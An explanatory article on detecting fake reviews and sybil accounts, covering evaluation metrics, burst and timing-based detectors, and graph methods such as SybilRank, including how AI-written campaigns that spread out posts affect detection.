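# Burst and graph detection of fake reviews, tested against AI-written campaigns that spread out their posts

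## Fake reviews, astroturfing and the traces a campaign leaves

Review spam consists of reviews that people post to mislead readers about a product or business, usually for pay. Sites such as Amazon, Yelp and TripAdvisor have dealt with it for as long as ratings have influenced what people buy, and computer scientists have published detection methods since the late 2000s.

Suppose a restaurant with 160 genuine reviews pays an agent for 40 five-star ones, all to appear within a month. The 40 are review spam. The purchase is also astroturfing, a campaign by one organiser that looks like the independent opinions of many people. The agent might recruit 40 strangers or run all 40 accounts directly. Either way, they are sybil accounts, which a single party controls or directs while they pose as separate people. A campaign is the set of accounts that post on the same target for the same organiser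 over some period. If the owner praises the restaurant once from a private account, that review is also spam, but it is not part of a campaign and gives a detector very little evidence.

Forty fake reviews is a plausible size for a campaign. *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) cites a finding by Lappas and colleagues that 50 fake reviews could make one TripAdvisor hotel more visible than another in 80% of cases.

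### Four kinds of trace

The restaurant's campaign can leave traces in the wording and timing of its reviews, the links between its accounts, and account records that only the platform sees.

If one person writes all 40 reviews, phrases and favourite dishes will probably recur. In extreme cases, the writer copies an earlier review. *Detecting Product Review Spammers using Rating Behaviors* (Lim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an Amazon user who complained about two different CD players in exactly the same words. Neither complaint looked odd until the researchers compared them.

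A restaurant that normally gets four reviews a month and suddenly gets 44 has had a burst, a period in which posts arrive faster than the usual rate predicts. Timing can also be measured for individual accounts. In *Spotting Opinion Spammers using Behavioral Footprints*, Mukherjee, Kumar and colleagues (2013) score each account by the gap between its first and last review. An account that posted everything on one day scores 1, and the score falls steadily to 0 at a gap of 28 days. They reason that genuine customers return to their accounts from time to time, whereas spammers are seldom long-standing members.

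When the agent has other clients, the same accounts will have praised several of them, and may also list one another as friends. Graph detection methods start from these links.

A review platform can see its users' IP addresses, locations, session logs, mouse movements and clicks. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues list these in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013) as data that Yelp could use but they could not obtain. Forty diners connecting from one IP address would look suspicious, but an outside researcher would not be able to see that they shared it. Published detectors therefore rely almost entirely on wording, timing, links and star ratings.

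### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each review or account a score, and somebody then decides how high a score must be before the site acts. Suppose that a detector sorts the restaurant's 200 reviews into four levels of suspicion:

| Suspicion | Bought reviews | Genuine reviews | Precision, flagging down to this row | Recall, flagging down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20 | 5 | 80% | 50% |
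| High | 10 | 15 | 60% | 75% |
| Middling | 6 | 44 | 36% | 90% |
| Low | 4 | 96 | 20% | 100% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake, and recall is the share of fake items that the detector flags. If a site flags the 50 reviews in the top two rows, it catches 30 of the 40 bought reviews, so precision is 30/50 and recall is 30/40. Many papers combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 67% here.

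Average precision summarizes the whole ranking. It weights the precision at each row by the recall that row adds, then sums the results. Here that gives 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.36 + 0.10 × 0.20, or about 0.62. A random ordering would give roughly 0.20, the share of fakes among all the reviews.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random fake item above a random genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The 40 bought reviews and 160 genuine ones form 6,400 pairs. Counting ties as half, the bought review ranks higher in 5,525 of them, so the AUC is 0.86. AUC doesn't depend on how rare fakes are. With ten times as many genuine reviews in every row, it would still be 0.86, but precision in the top two rows would drop from 60% to 13%.

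Accuracy, the share of all reviews that the detector classifies correctly, is the least informative measure when fakes are scarce. Flagging the top two rows gives 85% accuracy, but flagging nothing would still give 80%. Researchers often get round this by testing on equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, so that guessing scores 50%, but accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to precision on a live site.

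### From wording to behaviour

*Opinion Spam and Analysis* (Jindal and Liu, 2008), the first large study, collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million reviewers. It defined "spam" more broadly than later writers did, including reviews that discuss only a brand and posts that are not reviews. A classifier using 470 hand-labelled examples detected these two kinds easily, with an AUC of 0.987. Jindal and Liu also read a large number of reviews looking for untruthful ones, but could not reliably identify them from their wording.

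They looked for duplicate reviews instead, counting two reviews as duplicates when at least 90% of their two-word sequences overlapped. They excluded an account's repeats on a single product, since the customer may have clicked the button twice. That left 55,319 duplicates, including 50,869 in which an account reused its own text on different products. For manufactured goods, they trained a model to distinguish 4,488 duplicates from 218,514 other reviews, using 36 features of the review, the reviewer and the product. The AUC was 0.78 with all features, 0.725 with reviewer features alone and 0.63 with text features alone. The text features were crude, though, consisting of measures such as the shares of opinion words, capitals and numerals.

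Two years later, Lim and colleagues concluded more generally that a reviewer provides more evidence than a single review, which involves only one reviewer and one product. A reviewer may have left dozens of reviews to examine together. This argument does not apply to people who have written only one review, and they made up 68% of the Amazon reviewers in Jindal and Liu's data.

A well-known experiment then suggested that wording could identify fake reviews after all. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) compared 400 fake positive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, which online workers were paid one dollar each to write, with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. Three students judged 160 of these, half of them fake, and got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for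 perfect), was 0.11. All three tended to judge reviews truthful. The most trusting recognised 18.8% of the fakes, a rate that would catch seven or eight of the restaurant's 40. A classifier using word pairs and psychological word categories got 89.8% right. It had learned, among other things, that truthful reviewers mentioned concrete details such as the bathroom and the floor, while the hired writers often used "I" and mentioned husbands and vacations.

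Did this carry over to a commercial site? Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on Yelp, which runs a secret filter but displays the reviews that the filter removes. They took 58,517 reviews of Chicago restaurants, 14.3% of them filtered, and a smaller set of 5,678 hotel reviews, 14.1% filtered. They treated filtered reviews as fake and tested on equal numbers of each class. Accuracy was as follows:

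| Features | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Word pairs | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Behaviour | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Behaviour and word pairs | 84.8% | 86.1% |

"Behaviour" here means five measures of the account: the most reviews it posted in a day, its share of four- and five-star ratings, its average review length, how far its ratings differed from other people's, and the greatest similarity between any two of its reviews. Three quarters of the accounts with filtered reviews had posted six or more reviews in one day, while 90% of the other accounts had never posted more than three.

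The same word-pair method scored 88.8% on Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews, so the problem was in the data. To find out why, Mukherjee and colleagues compared word frequencies in fake and genuine reviews using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. It was 0.274 for the one-dollar reviews and 0.096 for Yelp restaurants. The hired workers used noticeably different words from real guests, while people whose Yelp reviews were filtered wrote much like everyone else and overused only a small set of words. A classifier trained on the one-dollar fakes and tested on Yelp hotels scored 53% to 55%, barely above chance.

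The paper infers from this that Yelp's filter probably works from behaviour. That is a reasonable guess, but the 86.1% measures agreement with Yelp, and if Yelp filters by behaviour, then behaviour will predict its decisions whether or not the reviews are fake. The paper does leave out features that filtering itself alters, such as friend counts and usefulness votes. Its further argument, that Yelp would hardly have kept an ineffective filter for seven years, is weaker. At the natural mix of about one filtered review in seven, the reported F1 is only about 32%.

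A later comparison, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024), avoids the circularity. The researchers knew which Amazon products had sought fake reviews because they had watched the sellers recruit reviewers. Shared reviewers between products gave an AUC of 0.890, metadata such as ratings and timing 0.874, review text 0.857, and all features combined, including images, 0.932. Wording is therefore useful when a detector can pool all of a product's reviews. The case for using links rests as much on how hard they are to avoid as on their accuracy, because a seller can ask for different words but has to draw on the same limited pool of paid reviewers as other sellers.

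### Where the labels come from

Every figure above depends on somebody having decided which reviews are fake, and each way of deciding tilts the test.

The largest labelled datasets take their labels from platform filters. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) uses 359,053 Yelp reviews, 36,885 of them labelled fake, and *Let Relations Speak* (2026) still tests on Yelp hotel and restaurant reviews. A detector can score well on these labels by imitating the filter, including its mistakes. Suppose Yelp removes 25 of a restaurant's 40 bought reviews. The remaining 15 are labelled genuine, so a detector that flags exactly those 40 reviews gets a precision of only 62.5%, even though every review it flags is fake. The public Amazon datasets in *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) use an even looser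 proxy, labelling reviews "helpful" or "unhelpful", though an unhelpful review may be honest.

Observing sellers buy reviews gives much more accurate labels. Sherry He and colleagues followed Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers looked for reviewers; the groups averaged about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. The researchers drew about 1,500 products from these groups and added 2,714 competitors for comparison. These labels identify products, but not which of a product's reviews the seller bought. They also miss sellers who recruit elsewhere, some of whose products may be in the comparison group. Confessions by paid reviewers can identify the exact reviews, but they are rare, and there is no reason to think that those who confess are typical.

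Commissioned fake reviews, such as those Ott and colleagues collected, are known for certain to be fake. But their writers had no accounts or posting history on the review site, so researchers cannot use these reviews to test detection methods based on timing or links. The writers also had no business interest in the hotel and little knowledge of it, as Mukherjee and colleagues object in their paper on behavioural footprints.

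Human judges who see only a review's text label it with accuracy close to chance, as the three students showed. Judges who also see the account's history have more evidence, but their own idea of what a spammer looks like influences their labels. A detector built on the same idea will then score well because it agrees with them.

The remaining option is for researchers to add invented accounts or machine-written reviews to real data. They know exactly what they added, and can vary the size and spread of the campaign. However, the campaign behaves as the researchers imagined it would, and any fakes already in the data count as genuine. The text may also lack variety. Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, note that existing datasets cover few subjects and few language models, and that detectors trained on them generalise poorly.

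### What a language model changes

With a language model, the agent can produce 40 reviews in 40 voices, each about the right restaurant, for very little money, and a search for copied text finds none of them. Readers can't reliably spot them either. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 300 British adults judged 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 machine-written ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, and language models did no better. People who write with language models daily may do better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that they recognise machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy, though training raises ordinary readers' accuracy only to about 55%.

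Meng and colleagues conclude that sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. Requiring it would make fake reviews more expensive but wouldn't rule them out, because the reviewers whom He and colleagues observed on Amazon bought the product and the seller refunded them.

Some evidence suggests that cheaper AI-written text has already reached review sites. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) examined 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 around the dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released models. In the week after such a date, the one-star share among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones. Short bursts of reviews also followed the release of new models. Similarity of wording did not change significantly. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows which of these reviews a machine wrote, and the researchers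 say they cannot estimate how common such reviews are.

Those bursts are consistent with the constraints that remain when a language model writes the reviews. The campaign still needs 40 accounts that the site will accept. Software agents can now do some of the work of running them, but the accounts must still exist and have histories. All 40 must review the same restaurant, and the owner wants the higher rating this season, which limits how far apart the agent can space the reviews.

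## Detecting bursts of reviews

A burst detector counts the reviews of a product or shop, or those posted by a single reviewer. It estimates the normal rate of reviews, smooths out small irregularities in the counts, and looks for peaks well above that rate. It then has to identify which accounts in a peak are suspect, since genuine reviews can also arrive in bursts.

If a shop averages four reviews a day and its customers post independently at a constant rate, the number of reviews in any period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The shop should therefore get about 8 reviews in two days, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the owner buys 40 reviews and they all appear within two days, the total of 48 is about 14 standard deviations above the mean, which would almost never happen by chance.

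### Finding the peaks

A real product's normal rate of reviews has to be estimated, and there may be few reviews to base the estimate on. Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, studied Amazon's software category, where 112,953 products had 210,761 reviews, fewer than two each on average. They divided the time between a product's first and last review into two-week bins and used the average number of reviews per bin as the normal rate.

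To smooth the counts they used kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped curve over each bin, scales it by the bin's share of the reviews, and adds the curves together. The smoothed value at time x is

f(x) = Σ (wᵢ/h) · K((x − xᵢ)/h)

where xᵢ is the position of bin i, wᵢ is its share of the reviews, K is the standard normal curve, and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of each curve. A small h leaves a jagged line with many spurious peaks, and a large one merges separate bursts. Fei and colleagues tried several values and kept one that looked neither too jagged nor too smooth.

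They then located the peaks and dropped any that fell in a bin with fewer reviews than average or consisted of a single review. They extended each remaining peak through the neighbouring bins on both sides for as long as those bins stayed above average. The reviews in each stretch made up one burst, and the category had 10,251 bursts.

This loose definition suits products whose average bin is nearly empty, and one burst the paper examines closely has only seven reviews. The shop expects 56 reviews a fortnight, and roughly half of its ordinary fortnights would be above average, so its detector would need a stricter threshold.

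### Deciding who in a burst is suspect

Fei and colleagues assume that the reviews in a burst are either mostly fake or mostly genuine. An organiser needs several fake reviews close together to shift a product's rating, so spammers tend to appear alongside other spammers, while a successful television advertisement brings in many genuine customers. The method therefore links every pair of reviewers who share a burst, and evidence against one counts to some extent against the other.

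Each reviewer can be a spammer, a non-spammer or "mixed", meaning they write both paid and honest reviews. The researchers set the strength of the links by hand. In their example, a spammer's neighbour is a spammer with probability 0.4, mixed with probability 0.35 and a non-spammer with probability 0.25. An algorithm called loopy belief propagation then spreads the evidence through the network by repeatedly updating each reviewer's probabilities from those of their neighbours.

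The links cannot show by themselves which groups are the fake ones. That evidence comes from five features of each account:

| Feature | Score, from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (suspicious) |
|---|---|
| Unverified purchases | Share of the account's reviews without Amazon's "Verified Purchase" mark |
| Rating deviation | Average distance between the account's rating and other people's average for the same product, divided by 4 |
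| Burst share | Share of the account's reviews that fall in bursts |
| Repetition | Average similarity in wording between pairs of the account's reviews |
| Concentration | 1 if all its burst reviews have the same date, falling to 0 when the first and last are two months apart |

The unverified share sets the starting estimate for each account, and the average of the other four features is used in every later round. Fei and colleagues considered the purchase mark their most reliable feature, but it is weaker against sellers who refund their reviewers' purchases, like those He and colleagues observed.

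The bursts contained 4,465 reviewers who had written more than one review. The method labelled 508 of them spammers, 794 non-spammers and the remaining 71% mixed. The researchers had no known fakes to check these labels against, so they used two substitute tests. First, they trained a classifier to distinguish the spammers' reviews from the non-spammers' using only the text, with equal numbers from each group so that guessing would score 50%. Second, three employees of an online shopping site examined the full profiles of 50 accounts from each group. The table compares the method with two simpler ones: k-means clustering, which sorts accounts by their features and ignores the links, and belief propagation using only the purchase mark.

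| Method | Text classifier, burst reviews | Text classifier, all reviews | "Spammers" whom the judges also called spammers | "Non-spammers" whom the judges called spammers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features without links | 57.5% | 53.9% | 14.3 of 50 | 11.7 of 50 |
| Links and purchase mark | 59.6% | 57.5% | 28 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Links and all features | 77.6% | 71.2% | 38 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The judges' figures are averages. The three judges agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71 for the reviewers the full method labeled as spammers and 0.84 for those it labeled as non-spammers.

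Both tests favour the full method, but neither is fully independent of it. The researchers sampled reviews rather than reviewers for the text test, so an account that repeats its own phrases could have reviews in both the training and the test data. Repetition is also one of the features used to label the accounts. The researchers had briefed the judges on signs such as unusual posting activity and devotion to one brand, which overlap with the ideas behind the method. K-means is a weak baseline because its clusters need not correspond to spam. A simple ranking by average feature score would have been a better check on what the links add. The study did not measure recall.

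The seven-review burst ran from 28 September to 10 October 2007, and the method labelled six of the seven reviewers spammers. Six had no verified purchases, six had posted at least three reviews in a single day, and six had reviewed other products of the same brand around the same time, some in identical words. Almost all of the product's good reviews were in this burst. Its bad reviews all gave one star and came later, at scattered times.

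### Telling an attack from a rush of customers

The features above are useless for reviewers who have written only one review, and Fei and colleagues left them out. *Review Spam Detection Via Temporal Pattern Discovery* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2012) had concentrated on these reviewers, who made up over 90% of the reviewers in its data. Since they have no history to examine, the paper looks for the period when a store is under attack instead of for individual spammers.

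Xie and colleagues observed that normal reviewers arrive at a steady rate, unrelated to whether ratings are high or low. A campaign of throwaway accounts changes the number of reviews, the average rating and the share of reviewers with only one review, all together. *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (Kumar, 2018) divides the procedure into three steps. Bayesian change-point detection finds when each series shifts, template matching picks out the shifts shaped like a burst, and a sliding window finds periods in which all three series burst at once. According to the survey *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), the matching allows for bursts that are only approximately alike. Xie and colleagues also ran the search at several time resolutions.

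Requiring three simultaneous jumps greatly reduces false alarms. If the three series were independent and each crossed its threshold by chance in one period out of 100, all three would cross together in one out of a million. In practice they are not independent, because a good promotion can bring in more customers, many of them new to the site and pleased with the price.

The requirement also makes the method easier to evade, because a campaign that uses accounts with other reviews does not raise the share of one-time reviewers. Ye, Kumar and Akoglu (2016), in *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals*, found a likely example on Flipkart, an Indian shopping site. A hair product received about 80 reviews in one week, mostly of three or four stars, but the share of one-time reviewers did not change. The accounts were young and had reviewed other hair products at the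 same time, with similar ratings.

Ye and colleagues' own method is more flexible and runs while the reviews are still coming in. It follows nine signals for each product, including the number of positive reviews, the evenness of the ratings, the age of the accounts and the regularity of the gaps between posts. One signal serves as the lead. When the lead is the number of positive reviews, the detector forecasts the next value from recent ones and raises an alarm if the actual number is much higher. It examines the other eight signals only after an alarm, looking back two periods in case one of them changed earlier. It counts only changes in the suspicious direction, such as a sudden fall in the variety of ratings. Products with more and larger anomalies go to the top of a list for human inspection.

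The choice of lead affects how many bursts the method catches. One game app had slipped from four stars to below three when it received bursts of mostly five-star reviews in weeks 168, 175, 182 and 189 of the data. The method caught only the first two with the average rating as lead, but all four with the number of positive reviews. The average was cumulative, so it became harder to move as reviews piled up. The even seven-week spacing and the many near-identical texts are good evidence of planning. But Ye and colleagues had no labelled campaigns, and they support the method with case studies like this one rather than with precision or recall.

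One of the bursts that Ye and colleagues examined came from real customers. On 8 March 2012 an episode of *The Big Bang Theory* featured an app that makes the sound of a whip. From the next day the app received many more reviews, its average rating rose, and the detector raised an alarm. Negative reviews also increased, but by less. Ye and colleagues say the detector usefully discovered a trend, which is fair if a person checks the alarm before anyone acts on it. A site that removed reviews automatically would have deleted those of real customers.

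Reviews on a second site can help distinguish a fake burst from a real one. *Think Outside the Dataset* (2019) compares sudden changes in a business's Yelp reviews with its reviews on TripAdvisor. If a newspaper praises a restaurant, reviews should rise on both sites, whereas a campaign bought for Yelp should appear only there. The paper's classifier reached 91% precision and 90% recall on 5,655 labelled reviews, and marked about 8% of all the Yelp reviews as fraudulent. But the labels came partly from the same analysis of sudden changes, so the precision and recall are probably overstated. The comparison also doesn't help when an organiser buys reviews on both sites.

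### The rhythm of a single account

Review timing can also be analyzed by reviewer instead of by product. In *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2016) used 2.76 million restaurant reviews from Dianping, a large Chinese review site, along with the label its commercial filter gave each one. They measured the gap between each review and the same person's previous one. On a logarithmic scale, the histogram of these gaps had two peaks, at about 12 minutes and 24 days, whereas a single steady posting rate would have produced one.

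Honest reviewers also post in both a fast and a slow mode. Tel Aviv University's *Review Spam Detection*, a set of lecture slides on this research, explains that this is likely because people go quiet for a while and then review several recent meals in one sitting. A short gap between reviews is therefore weak evidence of fakery on its own. But in both modes, the average gap before a genuine review was two to three times as long as before a fake one, and many more of the fake reviews came within 100 seconds of the previous review.

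The order of the gaps between reviews also helps distinguish spammers from honest reviewers. A spammer in the middle of a job posts at a constant pace, so one short gap predicts the next quite closely, while an honest reviewer's pace varies. Spammers differ from one another in how fast they post when they start work, but go quiet for similar lengths of time when they stop, and honest reviewers show the opposite pattern.

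Li and colleagues used these differences to build a detector based on a hidden Markov model. In this model, an account is always in one of two hidden states, active or inactive. Each state has its own average gap between reviews, and the account has some probability of switching states at every review. In the labelled version, they fit one model to known spammers and another to known non-spammers. For a new account, they calculated how probable its sequence of gaps would be under each model, multiplied that by how common each kind of account is, and chose the kind with the larger result.

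Suppose that active spammers average 10 minutes between reviews and active honest reviewers average 25. Under the model's exponential distribution, a 5-minute gap is then 1.85 times as likely from a spammer, and four in a row are nearly 12 times as likely. If one account in ten belongs to a spammer, those four gaps raise the probability that this account does from 10% to about 57%. This calculation leaves out the evidence from switching between states, which also helps the model. It did worse when Li and colleagues replaced the learned switching probabilities with equal ones.

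Using only timestamps, the model outperformed classifiers based on wording and behaviour, with the largest gain in recall. It found 85.41% of the "raised" accounts on Dianping, which made up over 40% of the labelled spammers. Operators build up these accounts with ordinary reviews before using them for pay. Because such an account behaves normally for months, its averages look normal, but its timestamps still show the change of pace when paid work begins.

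The results on Dianping's labels may be circular in the same way as those on Yelp's, because Dianping's filter combines over 100 algorithms, some of which may well use timing. Dianping's chief technology officer did put the filter's accuracy at about 95%, and few users complained about removals. The method also needs accounts with past reviews. *Bimodal Distribution and Co-Bursting in Review Spam Detection* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the work, kept only people with more than ten reviews, about 68,000 of the original 633,000.

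The hidden states also help to find groups. Earlier methods linked accounts that had reviewed the same places, but unrelated people often review the same popular restaurants. Li and colleagues linked two accounts only if they had co-bursted, meaning that both were in their active state when they reviewed the same restaurant less than three days apart, and counted how often this happened.

They then ran three clustering algorithms on each kind of network and measured purity, the share of accounts whose label matches the majority in their cluster. Purity was 0.69 to 0.72 with ordinary shared reviews and 0.83 to 0.88 with co-bursting. It does not measure whether the accounts in a cluster worked for the same organiser, which nobody outside the campaigns knew.

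A better example of what co-bursting can reveal is a pair of restaurants 100 metres apart, whose daily counts of fake reviews rose and fell together. In April and May 2013, 311 accounts posted fake reviews of one restaurant, 591 accounts posted fake reviews of the other, and 139 accounts posted fake reviews of both. Li and colleagues explain that spammer groups solicit business from owners, and that an owner is easier to persuade when a rival is already a customer.

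The 2017 version feeds co-bursting back into the model for individual accounts. Some of its measures count the other fake reviews a restaurant received at about the same time, so a site could use these measures only if it already had a filter to label fake reviews.

### Spreading 40 reviews over 60 days

Now suppose the shop's 40 bought reviews arrive evenly over 60 days, adding 0.67 a day to the usual four. The daily count has a standard deviation of 2, so the addition is only a third of a standard deviation, and no single day looks unusual. But over the 60 days, the expected total is 240 reviews with a standard deviation of 15.5, so the extra 40 put the shop 2.6 standard deviations above the expected total.

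The length of the window therefore decides what a detector can find. The last two columns give the excess in standard deviations, with the window placed where it catches the most bought reviews:

| Window | Expected reviews | Standard deviation | All 40 within two days | Spread over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 days | 8 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 0.5 |
| 14 days | 56 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
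| 60 days | 240 | 15.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 180 days | 720 | 26.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

During a campaign, the number of bought reviews in a window grows in proportion to the window's length, w days, but the random variation grows only with the square root of w. The excess is √w/3 standard deviations, and it is largest when the window covers the whole campaign, because a longer window only adds noise. Fixed windows can also split a burst. A burst of forty reviews within one calendar week puts that week 7.6 standard deviations above its expected count. If half of them arrive before midnight on Sunday and half after, each week is only 3.8 above.

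Nobody knows a campaign's length in advance, so a sensible detector tries windows of several lengths, as Xie and colleagues did. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, and false alarms are the main difficulty in detecting slow campaigns. A threshold of 2.6 standard deviations would flag about 50 of 10,000 honest shops in any 60-day period, or produce about 300 false alarms a year. It would also miss half of the shops that bought 40 reviews, because their genuine reviews are as likely to fall below the expected 240 as above it. If another 100 shops had bought such campaigns, the detector would flag about 50 of them along with about 50 honest shops.

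Spread-out campaigns are even harder to detect in real traffic, which varies more than the Poisson model allows because weekends, holidays and the weather change the number of customers. If the shop's underlying rate varies by just 10% from one 60-day period to another, the standard deviation of the total rises from 15.5 to 28.6 and the campaign's excess falls to 1.4 standard deviations. The same threshold of 280 reviews would then flag about 800 of the 10,000 honest shops. The two-day burst is still over 13 standard deviations above the expected count.

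The detector also has to estimate the normal rate. If it compares 60 days with the previous 60, variation in both totals reduces the excess to 1.8, even under the Poisson model. A forecast based on the last few weeks, like Ye and colleagues', is also weak against a steady campaign because those weeks soon include bought reviews, which raise the forecast.

Ye and colleagues set their threshold with Cantelli's inequality, which doesn't assume a particular distribution. Under this inequality, the probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). Guaranteeing at most 50 false alarms in 10,000 therefore requires a threshold of 14.1 standard deviations. The two-day burst just exceeds this threshold, while the 60-day campaign falls far below it.

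Spreading out the posts does much less to hide a campaign at a quiet business. The restaurant that gets four reviews a month would normally get 8 in 60 days, so 40 extra reviews over that period are 14 standard deviations above the expected count, the same as 40 extra in two days at the busy shop.

Using other signals can partly offset the loss in detection when a campaign spreads out its reviews. If the busy shop's genuine ratings average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.2, 40 five-star reviews raise the average of all 280 to 4.14, which is 2.0 standard deviations above normal for that many reviews. If volume and ratings vary independently in honest shops, the two signals together amount to about 3.2 standard deviations, and a threshold there would flag 6 honest shops in 10,000 instead of 50. The independence assumption is weak, because an honest shop that hires a better cook or cuts its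 prices will also get more reviews and higher ratings.

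## Ranking accounts by their links to trusted accounts

Spreading 40 reviews from 40 accounts over 60 days may hide the reviews from a burst detector, but it doesn't change who the accounts are friends with. An organiser can open thousands of accounts for almost nothing and link them to one another, whereas a genuine person has to agree to each friendship with a fake account. If few people agree, there will be few attack edges, the links between fake (sybil) accounts and genuine ones. A site that already trusts some accounts can then look for accounts that are poorly connected to them.

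### Random walks from a genuine account

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) developed this idea in *SybilGuard* for peer-to-peer networks, where no central operator checks who joins and each user decides whom to deal with. They used "friend" to mean someone, such as a colleague or relative, whom the user trusts not to run fake accounts. Most friendships on a website are much weaker.

Their method relies on random walks, which move from an account to one of its friends, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. With n genuine accounts and g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a random genuine account crosses an attack edge with probability at most gl/n. For a million genuine accounts and 100 attack edges, this bound is 0.1% for a 10-step walk and 20% for a 2,000-step walk.

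SybilGuard uses walks called random routes, in which each account fixes in advance which link a route will leave by, depending on the link it arrived by. Two routes that pass along the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. A user accepts a stranger only if their routes meet. In a simulated network of a million accounts, routes of about 2,000 steps were long enough for most genuine users to accept one another.

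A fake account's route must cross an attack edge before it can meet a genuine user's route, and all the routes that cross the same edge merge. When they reach the user's route, they differ only in how many steps they have taken, and the user accepts only one account for each possible number. A single attack edge therefore lets in at most about 2,000 fake accounts, even if the organiser has created a million.

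Two years later, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced this to about 10. It replaced the one long route with many short ones, each roughly long enough that where a random walk ends barely depends on where it started. In samples from three real networks, including Friendster and LiveJournal, that took 10 to 20 steps. SybilLimit compares only the last link of each route, and each of these links can count for just one account in each round of routes. Because the routes are short, an attacker can claim few of these links. Some of a user's own routes will still reach fake accounts, so SybilLimit also caps the number of strangers that any one route can admit.

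### Spreading trust and stopping early

A website's operator can see the whole friendship network, so it can score every account at once. SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, built for this purpose, starts by dividing a fixed amount of trust equally among accounts that staff have checked, called seeds. At each step, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them:

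Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u)

Here Tᵢ(v) is the trust that account v holds after i steps, the sum runs over v's friends u, and deg(u) is u's number of friends. The process stops after about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and lists the lowest-scoring accounts first for inspection.

Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five genuine accounts and four fakes, starting with 648 units of trust on two of the genuine ones. After four steps, the genuine accounts have 30 to 48 units per friend and the fakes have 5 to 18. After more than 50 steps, every account has 27 units per friend and the ranking is useless. Stopping early works because trust spreads quickly among the genuine accounts but leaks slowly through the attack edges. Dividing by the number of friends prevents fakes from rising just by befriending one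 another.

### How the total grows with attack edges

SybilLimit admits O(log n) fake accounts per attack edge. SybilRank has a similar guarantee if the attack edges fall at random: at most O(g log n) fakes rank above genuine accounts. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the total grows but not what it is. The figures of 2,000 and 10 per edge come from experiments on the simulated network of a million accounts. Multiplying them out gives these totals:

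| Attack edges | SybilGuard, about 2,000 fakes per edge | SybilLimit, about 10 fakes per edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 40 |
| 500 | 1 million | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 million | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | no limit | 1 million |

The size of the network has little effect. Growing from a million accounts to 100 million raises log n by only a third, while doubling the attack edges doubles the total. Even SybilLimit's guarantee is weak against a campaign of 40 accounts, because a total of four friendships with genuine users could be enough to admit all 40.

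SybilRank's accuracy also falls as attack edges accumulate. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 fake accounts to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three fakes, the AUC fell to about 0.70.

It did much better on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million accounts. Staff inspected random samples from blocks of 50,000 accounts, starting with the lowest ranked. Every sampled account in the first block was fake, as were about 90% of those in the lowest 200,000. By comparison, only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. Higher up the ranking, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, which Cao and colleagues attribute to fakes that had befriended many genuine users. These figures measure precision. The recall is unknown because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number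 of fakes confidential.

Tuenti was also a favourable place to test the method. People could join only by invitation, so every fake account began with a link to its inviter, and the fakes were densely linked to one another. The researchers also set aside very new accounts and removed links from accounts with extremely many friends.

### Fake accounts with many genuine friends

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) found a very different pattern of links among about 660,000 fake accounts banned by Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. Between 70% and 80% of them had no link to any other fake. Most of the rest belonged to one connected group of 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 links to genuine users (attack edges), or about 155 attack edges per account. At 10 fakes per attack edge, SybilLimit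 would allow this group 98 million accounts, so it would not constrain the group.

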